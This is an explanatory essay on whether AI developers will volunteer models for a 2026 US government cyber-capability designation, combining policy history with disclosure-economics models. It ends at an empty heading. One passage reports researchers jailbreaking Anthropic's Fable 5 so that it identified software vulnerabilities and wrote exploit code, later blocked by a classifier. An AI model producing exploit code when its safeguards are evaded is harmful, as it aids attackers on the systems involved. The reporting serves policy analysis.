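# Adverse selection when AI developers choose whether to seek a government capability designation

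## What is a capability designation, and which part of it is voluntary?

A capability designation is an official finding that an AI model's abilities pass a set threshold. The United States has had one since June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 created the "covered frontier model", a label for models with advanced hacking ability. Officials want to look at such models before release, but the government learns about unreleased models mainly from the developers who choose to show them.

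The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests AI models under voluntary agreements. It has completed more than 40 evaluations before deployment, some of them on models that are still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. These evaluations need the developer's cooperation because nobody outside the company has the model yet.

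Economists call this worry adverse selection. George Akerlof gave the standard example in a 1970 paper on used cars, "The Market for 'Lemons'". Suppose half of used cars are sound and worth $10,000 each, and half are faulty and worth $4,000. Sellers know which kind they own but buyers do not, so buyers offer about $7,000, the average. Owners of sound cars refuse that price and withdraw the cars buyers most want. Owners of faulty cars accept it, and buyers who notice this cut their offers towards $4,000.

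A voluntary testing program can go wrong in a similar way. The developer knows more about its model than the government does, and the government most wants to see the models that could do the most harm. If a positive finding brings scrutiny and delay, the developers of those models may have the most reason to stay away. Adverse selection here means that the riskiest models are the least likely to enter the program. Advantageous selection is the reverse pattern, in which the safest or most careful developers join. The program can then look successful from the inside even while the riskiest models remain outside. It helps to specify whether selection is by the model's risk or the developer's care, because a careful developer may well own a very dangerous model.

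### Section 3 of the executive order

The order followed alarm over Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic withheld it in April 2026, citing the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The company gave a preview version to 150 organizations in cyber defense so that they could patch the flaws first, and the order later set out a similar arrangement. An earlier draft of the order proposed a 90-day preview for the government. President Trump rejected that draft in May, hours before a planned signing, and the final version of June 2 allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the change lets companies comply "without delaying new model releases", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role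 to NSA*.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to build a classified test and a voluntary framework around it. The Treasury secretary leads the work with the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

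The officials' first task, under Section 3(a), is to set up a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, here meant to measure "advanced cyber capabilities". The officials must then set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Developers cannot look up this threshold. The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects a definition to emerge only inside the classified process. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and they have no deadline to respond.

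It is unclear what the NSA director decides, because the words "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follow one clause about setting the threshold and another about sharing assessments. Wilson Sonsini reads them as the power to decide whether a particular model qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads them as covering both the standard and the decision on each model, and objects that no outside body is in a position to catch errors. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) instead connects the director's power to the sharing of assessments. Most commentators follow the first or second reading, and under either one the NSA director decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and other officials.

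Under the framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government to determine whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, organizations that get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them.

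The order's 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although press accounts often describe it as running up to public release. The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage that follows, so the public could wait well beyond 30 days. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could also give the government less time with the model.

Section 3(c) rules out compulsion by providing that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous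 threshold is the groundwork a mandatory regime would need.

On paper, a developer that ignores Section 3 breaks no rule in it, but the clause limits only what officials can set up under that section and leaves their other powers unchanged. Wilson Sonsini notes that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for export controls, and that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to require information from model developers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which is why the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

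### Being labeled, asking for the label, and giving access

Discussion of the order often runs together three acts that have different owners.

| Act | Who decides | Can the developer decline? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being labeled | The NSA director | No | A finding that the model passes a classified threshold |
| Asking for a determination | The developer | Yes | An approach to the government about a model under development |
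| Giving access | The developer | Yes | Up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners |

"Opting in" can mean asking for a designation or giving access to the model, and a developer may do one without the other. It may ask, receive a positive answer and then keep the model to itself, though by then the government knows that the model exists and has formed a view of it. A developer may also let CAISI test a model under a separate agreement without asking the NSA for anything.

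On the day of the order, Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote that developers can choose whether to hand over access but can't decline the label. In the post, which Breaking Defense quoted, he said the NSA decides on the label using a classified benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest.

This reading of the text is right. Section 3(a) doesn't mention the developer's consent, and the order's closing provisions say that it creates no right enforceable against the government. Wilson Sonsini likewise sees little room for a participating developer to challenge a determination, because the record is classified and there is no standard. The designation itself imposes no duty under the order. Its main effect, as the Federation of American Scientists piece explains, is to determine which models the government then asks participating developers to hand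 over.

But a legal power to label a model is of little use if the government can't test the model, and whether it can depends heavily on whether the model has been released. Once a company sells access to a model, the NSA can use it much as any other customer would. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers in August 2026, after their public release in July, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency would not even need an account to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it. Koopman's warning therefore matters in practice for released models.

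Even there, the developer's help matters. Companies build safeguards into their products that block many hacking requests, so testing the ordinary product may understate what the underlying model can do. Nextgov reported that OpenAI loosened a model's cybersecurity safeguards to measure how well the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities. An outside tester without the company's cooperation would have to get around those safeguards or accept a lower score.

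The agency has far less evidence about an unreleased closed model. It could extrapolate from the developer's previous model, public announcements or what the company tells another agency. That might support a guess about the label, but a benchmark score requires running the model on the tasks. The order contains no procedure for obtaining a model from a developer that declines, as Wilson Sonsini points out. So although a developer cannot decline the label, the government can hardly apply it with confidence before release, when the program is supposed to work, unless the developer cooperates.

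Section 3(b) provides for access to covered frontier models, which implies that the determination comes first. But the government can hardly make a determination on a model under development without some access to it or test results from the company. The order does not specify what a developer must provide when it requests a determination. If a request in practice means giving officials the model to test, a developer that fears government access would have reason not to make one.

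Officials have said little about how far this has gone. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on August 27, 2026, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had provided an unreleased system. Defense One noted that "access" might mean using a model through a company's own service, installing a version inside a government environment, or testing it against classified networks. Only some of these arrangements would let the NSA learn anything about a model before its release.

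### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and an official said talks were under way with "many more" companies, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, White House staff went through the text with invited companies. Most public information about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings.

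Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, keep them in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them and log every access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions.

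This definition differs from the order in three ways. Section 3(a) of the order refers specifically to cyber capabilities and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework excludes open-weight models and adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released. Its phrase "national security risks" could also cover more than hacking. Finally, "state of the art" is a relative standard that rises whenever a better model appears, so a model might have the same hacking ability that caused alarm in April and still fall outside the definition because its rivals have improved. How the definition relates to the classified threshold is not publicly known.

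The exclusion of open-weight models fits the administration's policy of promoting them. On the day of the briefings, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. The administration argues that open models cut costs, support academic research and let organizations use AI without sending sensitive data to a provider. Nextgov noted that it is unclear how the government will assess the security risks of the technology it hopes to spread. The order envisages determinations on models "under development", when a developer could still change course. The preference for near-final models leaves little time for that, because the determination would come shortly before launch.

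The White House does not plan to publish the framework. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said that only participating companies would get the details. The benchmarking process and the threshold are classified, the former by the order, but the framework is unclassified and officials are withholding it by choice. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Senator Budd's letter had already raised reports in June that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its test findings.

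Several groups have tried to get the text. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On September 9 more than two dozen organizations from left and right asked the president to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The lawsuit soon produced 132 pages, but Gary Marcus found nearly everything of substance blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

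In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models were covered and who had access to the framework among the unknowns. The White House cyber office then refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal became public around the start of November. As of early December 2026, it is the last known development, and there is no sign of a published definition or a list of participants. A developer that was not present in August can in principle still ask for a determination, but it would have to do so without having read the terms.

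## Is the choice free, and what does a developer gain or lose?

Formally, a developer can ignore the framework without penalty, so it has reason to opt in only if the benefits of the review outweigh the drawbacks. Because the terms are secret, most evidence of either comes from press reports, company statements and the way the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### What opting in costs

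Companies complained most about delay. President Trump dropped the earlier draft of the order because they and David Sacks warned that a 90-day review was too burdensome, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. A model held back that long might already face a newer rival at launch. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). But executives at several of the largest companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, and Trump approved the new version once he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

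MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports Sacks's praise for the shorter window. His argument that it need not delay releases holds if the government's review runs alongside testing that the company would do anyway. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, for example, describes spending "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses before launch. Suppose a developer needs 25 days for such tests and gives the government access on the first day. A full 30-day review would then delay the launch by 5 days, and a 90-day review would delay it by 65.

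That overlap shrinks if companies follow the officials' preference for near-final models. Time can also pass outside the window, since officials have no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, noted that they also have no firm deadline for giving input on which trusted partners may receive the model afterwards. Sacks also said the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for minor updates, but the order's text contains no such limit.

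A review could also temporarily prevent a developer from using its own model. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's staff, although the phrase could also refer to government employees. AI companies use unreleased models internally, so on Nolan's reading a developer could lose much of the use of its best model for up to a month. Officials may see that as a benefit, since internal use has been overlooked in many earlier governance proposals.

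Sharing a model also creates new chances for theft or leaks. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) advises companies whose main assets are models and training methods to carefully control what they share and on what terms. The developer has to trust the agencies to apply the order's protections. One of the lead agencies, CISA, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The policy researcher Samuel Hammond, also quoted in the LessWrong commentary, warned that submitting models to a spy agency could reduce trust in American AI, and demand for it, in Europe and elsewhere.

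A developer also cannot easily prepare for a test whose threshold is secret. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, observed that most lab employees have no security clearance, so the researchers training a model would not know whether the order applies to it. Even a developer that knew the threshold would not know what to do after crossing it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew which safeguards would make officials comfortable with broadly releasing a Mythos-level model.

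The biggest risk to a developer is that a positive finding leads to restrictions. If the 30 days end in disagreement, the developer can apparently release the model anyway, but the Brennan Center notes that companies know they could face legal and financial backlash for doing so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) raises the possibility that officials will use early access to impose "soft mandates". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points to a more extreme outcome, in which a model never reaches the public and stays with the government and a few trusted partners.

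### The restrictions of June and July 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could take a model off the market. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

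On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the stated concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the problem.

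The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

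Anthropic disputed that this was serious. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders shared it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

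On June 26 OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only as a limited preview for roughly 20 customers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the negotiations. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it was the version with more safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*).

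The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company reported that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress quotes that report as evidence of a licensing system.

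### What the two companies had shared beforehand

Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In its June 12 statement, the company wrote that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards over the preceding weeks. It later added that it had been working with US government partners on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years. Anthropic did not disclose how many of the hours the government contributed, which agencies took part, or whether officials had also tested the model without its safeguards. After the controls ended, it promised "expanded early access to both the models and the safeguards", which suggests that the earlier access had been narrower.

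OpenAI wrote that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the government before June 26. That could describe a briefing, test results or a demonstration, and the company did not say it had given officials a model to test. It also wrote that it had told the government about its preview partners' participation. AsiaOne reported a stronger role for the government, in which only customers approved by the administration could use the model.

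Neither company had fully opted in under the order, because officials did not finish the framework until August, and neither mentioned an NSA determination. The two cases are still the best available evidence on how officials treat a developer that cooperates.

Testing with the government did not protect Anthropic's model from sudden removal, but it may not have caused the removal either, since the evidence that persuaded officials came from Amazon. OpenAI's experience may look more discouraging to a company deciding whether to come forward, because officials asked OpenAI to hold back its launch after it told them what its models could do. They might have asked anyway, given the alarm over Mythos. OpenAI still fared better than Anthropic, because it waited about two weeks for clearance and never had to withdraw a product, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access for 19 days to one they were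 already using.

### What a developer gains

Cooperating has some documented benefits. The order gives a participating developer a say in choosing trusted partners, who may include its own customers, but that say is limited. The government had already vetoed some expansions of Project Glasswing, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Participating companies also learn the terms that others have to guess at, and some have helped shape them. Anthropic reported working with officials for ten weeks on the approach behind the order.

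The evidence that developers gain early warning of objections is mixed. OpenAI heard the government's concern before its launch, when it could still change its plans. But Anthropic launched after weeks of joint testing and received the decisive objection three days later. Government testers can warn a developer about the flaws they find, but other people will keep looking for flaws once the model is public.

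The reputational gain is still hypothetical. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved", but nobody has published evidence that buyers behave this way. Just Security suggests that the leading firms could gain legitimacy from the state and use the trusted-partner arrangement to keep competitors out. Hammond's warning about foreign customers suggests that the same review might help a company's sales at home but hurt them in Europe.

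Developers that opt in might gain federal sales, though there is little evidence of this so far. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the government can use procurement to impose the mandate that the order disclaims. An agency could, for example, buy only models that have been through the review. Section 2(c) of the White House order also tells officials to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. The designation might therefore bring customers, but the order does not require agencies to favor developers that opt in.

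Protection against sudden intervention would probably be worth more to a developer than any of these, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Officials have not publicly promised to leave a reviewed model alone, and the order gives companies no enforceable protection. OpenAI's smoother path is consistent with early contact helping, but Anthropic also had early contact.

### Is this licensing?

A license is permission a company must obtain before it can lawfully do something. The administration says no such requirement exists. Sacks wrote that the order expressly forbids a licensing regime and that Trump would not allow one to develop. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, told WIRED that the order reflected a "commonsense approach of collaborating with industry".

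Critics on the left and the right argue that the government now in effect licenses models. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the export controls and the restricted GPT-5.6 launch together amount to licensing without a statute. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who gets access to the newest models. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation called the arrangement involuntary.

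Others on the free-market side were less sure when the order came out. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), ICLE praised the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that the review could become gatekeeping that favors established companies. Chilson thought the order might even improve on the informal dealings that preceded it. Those judgments predate the June restrictions.

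The administration is right about the order's text, but within a month of the order, the release of two companies' leading models depended on the government's agreement. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The directive to Anthropic had legal force. OpenAI received only a request, which it could in principle have refused, but the directive issued two weeks earlier gave it good reason to comply. OpenAI said it saw the limited preview as the strongest path to broad availability but did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

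The Center for American Progress goes beyond this evidence when it says the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests, because Anthropic had cooperated on testing before the directive arrived. The Brennan Center recounts a better example from an earlier contract dispute. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has since refused a review under the August framework, or what happened if one did, because the list of participants is secret.

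### How a threat changes the decision

A credible threat of intervention can draw in companies that would rather not take part, including those with the most alarming models, but only to the extent that cooperation makes intervention less likely. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost a developer $100 million and has a 20 percent chance of happening if the developer stays away. If cooperation cuts that chance to 5 percent, it saves the developer $15 million on average, so a review that costs less than that is worth accepting. If the chance is 20 percent either way, the threat gives the developer no reason to cooperate, however large the loss. And if talking to officials draws their attention to a model they would otherwise have ignored, the threat gives the developer a reason to stay away.

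So far the largest companies have begun working more closely with the government. Anthropic responded to the June controls by promising officials earlier access, along with dedicated staff and computing power for government testing. It also asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. In August the companies invited to the White House agreed to the proposed arrangement, according to Nolan. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside that group may not opt in because they know too little about the terms.

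A developer can also take part without cooperating fully. A company that fears the consequences of a bad result can attend every meeting but hand over its model late, answer only the questions officials ask, and not mention its most worrying internal tests. A threat strong enough to bring every leading developer into the program could therefore still leave the government poorly informed about their models.

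## What does the economics of voluntary disclosure predict?

A government that cannot require developers to apply for a designation can still draw inferences about those that don't. Economists have studied this kind of inference since about 1980, mostly for companies deciding what to tell customers and investors. Their best-known result is that silence can become so suspicious that almost everyone discloses, a process they call unraveling. If unraveling worked for AI models, the government would not need to make participation a legal duty, because staying out would reveal as much as taking part.

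### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller announces "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, buyers should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, the seller does best to give the exact number. The owners of sound cars in Akerlof's example could not use disclosure in this way, because they could not prove that their cars were sound.

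Disclosure can also spread in steps. Suppose AI models have capability scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay each developer according to their best estimate of its model's score. At first, only developers whose models score 90 or more publish their scores. The remaining scores average 45, so customers treat every unpublished model as a 45, and any developer whose model scores higher can gain by publishing. Once those developers publish, the average unpublished score drops to 22.5, which gives developers with models above 22.5 a reason to publish too. This continues until only a developer whose model scores 0 has nothing to gain.

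If the audience is a regulator that imposes burdens in proportion to its estimate, rather than customers, developers want to look weak, and those with the least capable models disclose first. If only those below 10 publish, the rest average 55, so everyone below 55 gains by publishing. The silent average then rises to 77.5, and the process continues until only the developer of the most capable model is silent. In theory, the regulator could identify the most dangerous models without seeing them, because their developers would be the last to stay silent.

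Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result, with a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. In his model, the informed party has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The decision-maker responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavorable, so the informed party does best by disclosing everything relevant.

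Unraveling occurs only if disclosure costs nothing and the audience can verify what is disclosed. The audience must also know that the company has the information, draw a conclusion from its silence, and act on that conclusion. All of these conditions are doubtful for an unreleased AI model.

A developer's claims are harder to check when it wants its model to look weak. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can easily check after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A claim that an AI model can find software flaws is like the diamond's weight, because the developer can have the model find some. A claim that the model cannot find them is closer to the doctor's claim, because a low score may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or left the safeguards on. Test results can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability,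 but they cannot firmly establish an upper limit. A developer facing a regulator that penalizes capability needs to prove that upper limit, whereas the apple seller only had to prove a minimum.

Milgrom points out that the full-disclosure result also assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." In a variant where the buyer has time to take in only some of the data, the seller picks the most favorable pieces. A 30-day review resembles that variant if the developer chooses which internal tests to show. Officials should then assume that the tests they did not see are at least as worrying as the most worrying one they saw.

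### Disclosure costs

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free and found that some companies then stay silent even when their audience is fully rational. A disclosure cost is any loss a developer suffers from revealing information, except losses caused by what others infer from it. For a government review, it includes staff time and the risk of theft. A launch delay does not count if officials seek it because they find the model dangerous, since it results from what they learned.

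Let x be a model's capability, again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let c be the disclosure cost in the same units. If customers reward capability, a developer that discloses gets x − c. A silent developer gets the average capability that customers expect among silent models. Developers with strong models disclose and those with weak models do not, so there is a threshold t below which everyone stays silent, and the silent models average t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

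t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If disclosure costs 10, developers whose models are worth less than 20 stay silent, and customers who understand this value a silent developer's model at 10. A developer whose model is worth 30 gets 20 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent, so it discloses. A developer whose model is worth 15 would get only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent.

If a regulator burdens capability instead, a developer that discloses bears x + c. The silent group is now at the top of the scale, from t to 100, and its average is (t + 100)/2. The developer at the threshold is indifferent when:

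t + c = (t + 100)/2, so t = 100 − 2c

With the same disclosure cost of 10, developers of models with capability above 80 stay silent, and the regulator should estimate an undisclosed model's capability at 90. A developer with a model at 95 bears a burden of 90 if it stays silent and 105 if it discloses. A developer with a model at 50 bears 90 if it stays silent and only 60 if it discloses. This is adverse selection by capability, because only the developers of the most powerful models stay out of the program.

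When disclosure is costly, Grossman's rule of assuming the worst no longer holds exactly. The right estimate for a silent model is the average of the silent group, which is 90 here rather than 100. The bigger problem for officials is knowing whether the silent models are weak or strong. Silence suggests one of the weakest models if developers mainly want to impress customers, but one of the strongest if they mainly fear a regulator.

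The calculation for customers is a special case of a general rule in Smith's Stanford University lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Under that rule, the threshold minus the cost of disclosure must equal the average value of the companies below the threshold. No company discloses once the cost reaches the gap between the highest possible value and the overall average, which is 50 in this example. Verrecchia's (2001) survey, *Essays on Disclosure*, confirms that every company discloses when the cost is zero and that the silent group grows as the cost rises.

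Better tests might reduce the number of developers that stay silent. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson 2001) summarizes a 1990 result that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. But Verrecchia's survey cites later models with the opposite result, so a more precise government benchmark would not necessarily lead more developers to seek the designation.

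Smith also mentions a common criticism of these models, that they assume disclosure costs every company the same. This assumption fits AI poorly because the developer of the strongest model has the most to lose from a leak. Suppose instead that the cost is one fifth of a model's capability, so that it still averages 10. When customers reward capability, this change makes everyone disclose, because the weakest developers now have almost nothing to lose. When a regulator burdens capability, the threshold falls from 80 to about 71 and the silent group grows by almost half, so leak risk reduces disclosure most among the strongest developers, about whom officials most need information.

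### When silence has no consequence

Developers below 80 came forward in the regulator example only because the regulator treated silent models as if they had a score of 90. If the regulator places no burden on silent developers, nobody discloses, because disclosure brings a burden of x + c and silence brings none. Even a developer with a score of 1 would take on a burden of 11 by disclosing. The incentive to disclose to customers doesn't have this weakness, because customers who doubt a product can pay less for it, whereas a regulator needs the power and the will to act on its suspicion.

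A regulator may also act only some of the time. Let r be the chance that it places the burden it thinks appropriate on a silent developer. The condition at the threshold becomes t + c = r(t + 100)/2. With a cost of 10, the results are:

| Chance that the regulator acts on silence | Developers who disclose | Average capability of the silent group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Those below 80 | 90 |
| 80% | Those below 50 | 75 |
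| 50% | Those below 20 | 60 |
| 20% or less | None | 50 |

Participation falls quickly as the threat of regulatory action weakens, and silence becomes less informative. When the regulator acts half the time, four fifths of developers stay silent, and the average capability of their models is only slightly above the average for all models. The developers that still come forward have the least capable models, so they are the ones the regulator least needs to hear from.

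Milgrom described an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the seller says nothing informative, but considered it unnatural because a buyer would hardly ignore precise, useful information. Such an equilibrium is more plausible when the buyer is a government that has told developers participation is voluntary. Officials still have other powers, such as the export controls of June 2026, but those encourage disclosure only if officials are more likely to use them when developers stay silent.

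The covered frontier model designation is also a yes-or-no label, while the burden in these examples rises smoothly with capability. Suppose the label applies to scores above 80 and costs a developer 30, and asking for a determination costs 10. If every developer below 80 asks in order to be cleared, officials can treat any developer that doesn't ask as covered. Developers below 80 then have reason to keep asking, because paying 10 lets them avoid paying 30.

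But it can also be stable for every developer to stay silent. If nobody asks, a silent model has a 20 percent chance of being above 80, and a regulator that bases the burden on that chance imposes 6. No developer will pay 10 to avoid a burden of 6. Which pattern emerges depends on what each developer expects the others to do, and all of them are better off if everyone stays silent. A classified threshold makes clearance harder to achieve, because a developer near it cannot tell whether asking would clear its model or get it labeled.

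Silence could also lead to regulation of a whole industry. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) discuss voluntary disclosure as a way to prevent this. They quote Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who urged hedge funds to regulate themselves to avoid "unwelcome government intervention". An AI developer might disclose for the same reason, but it would bear the whole burden of disclosure and share the benefit with every rival. This incentive is probably strongest for the few largest companies, whose silence would be most likely to prompt new rules.

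### Doubt about whether the developer knows

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) found another reason some companies stay silent, which applies even when disclosure is free. Some companies have no information to disclose and cannot prove it. A company with bad news can then stay silent and hope the audience mistakes it for one of them. Verrecchia notes that doubt about whether a company has information works like a disclosure cost, because it weakens the inference that silence means bad news.

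Suppose that each developer has a 20 percent chance of having no usable evidence about its model's hacking ability. Models without evidence average 50, like models in general. Developers with evidence stay silent if their score is above some threshold t, and with free disclosure t must equal the regulator's estimate for a silent model. That estimate is a weighted average of 50 and the midpoint between t and 100, with weights that reflect how many silent developers are of each kind:

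t = [0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (100 − t)/100 × (t + 100)/2] / [0.2 + 0.8 × (100 − t)/100]

The threshold is a score of about 69. Developers with evidence of a higher score stay silent, and the regulator treats all silent developers as if they had scored 69. About 45 percent of the silent developers have no evidence to report, so a regulator that assumed the worst about them all would often be wrong. Developers with the strongest models benefit from this uncertainty. As the regulator becomes less sure that developers have evidence, the threshold falls towards 50 but never below it, so developers with evidence that their models are weaker than average still come forward.

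Smith suggests that doubt about whether a company has information explains silence well in drug development, where outsiders don't know when trial results arrive. Where managers clearly have the information, Smith considers disclosure costs the more likely explanation. AI developers could fit either description. Officials can reasonably assume that OpenAI or Anthropic has measured the hacking ability of its best model, but they may not know whether a smaller company has done so, or even whether its next model exists yet. A developer could also keep officials in doubt by choosing not to test.

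### How people react to silence in practice

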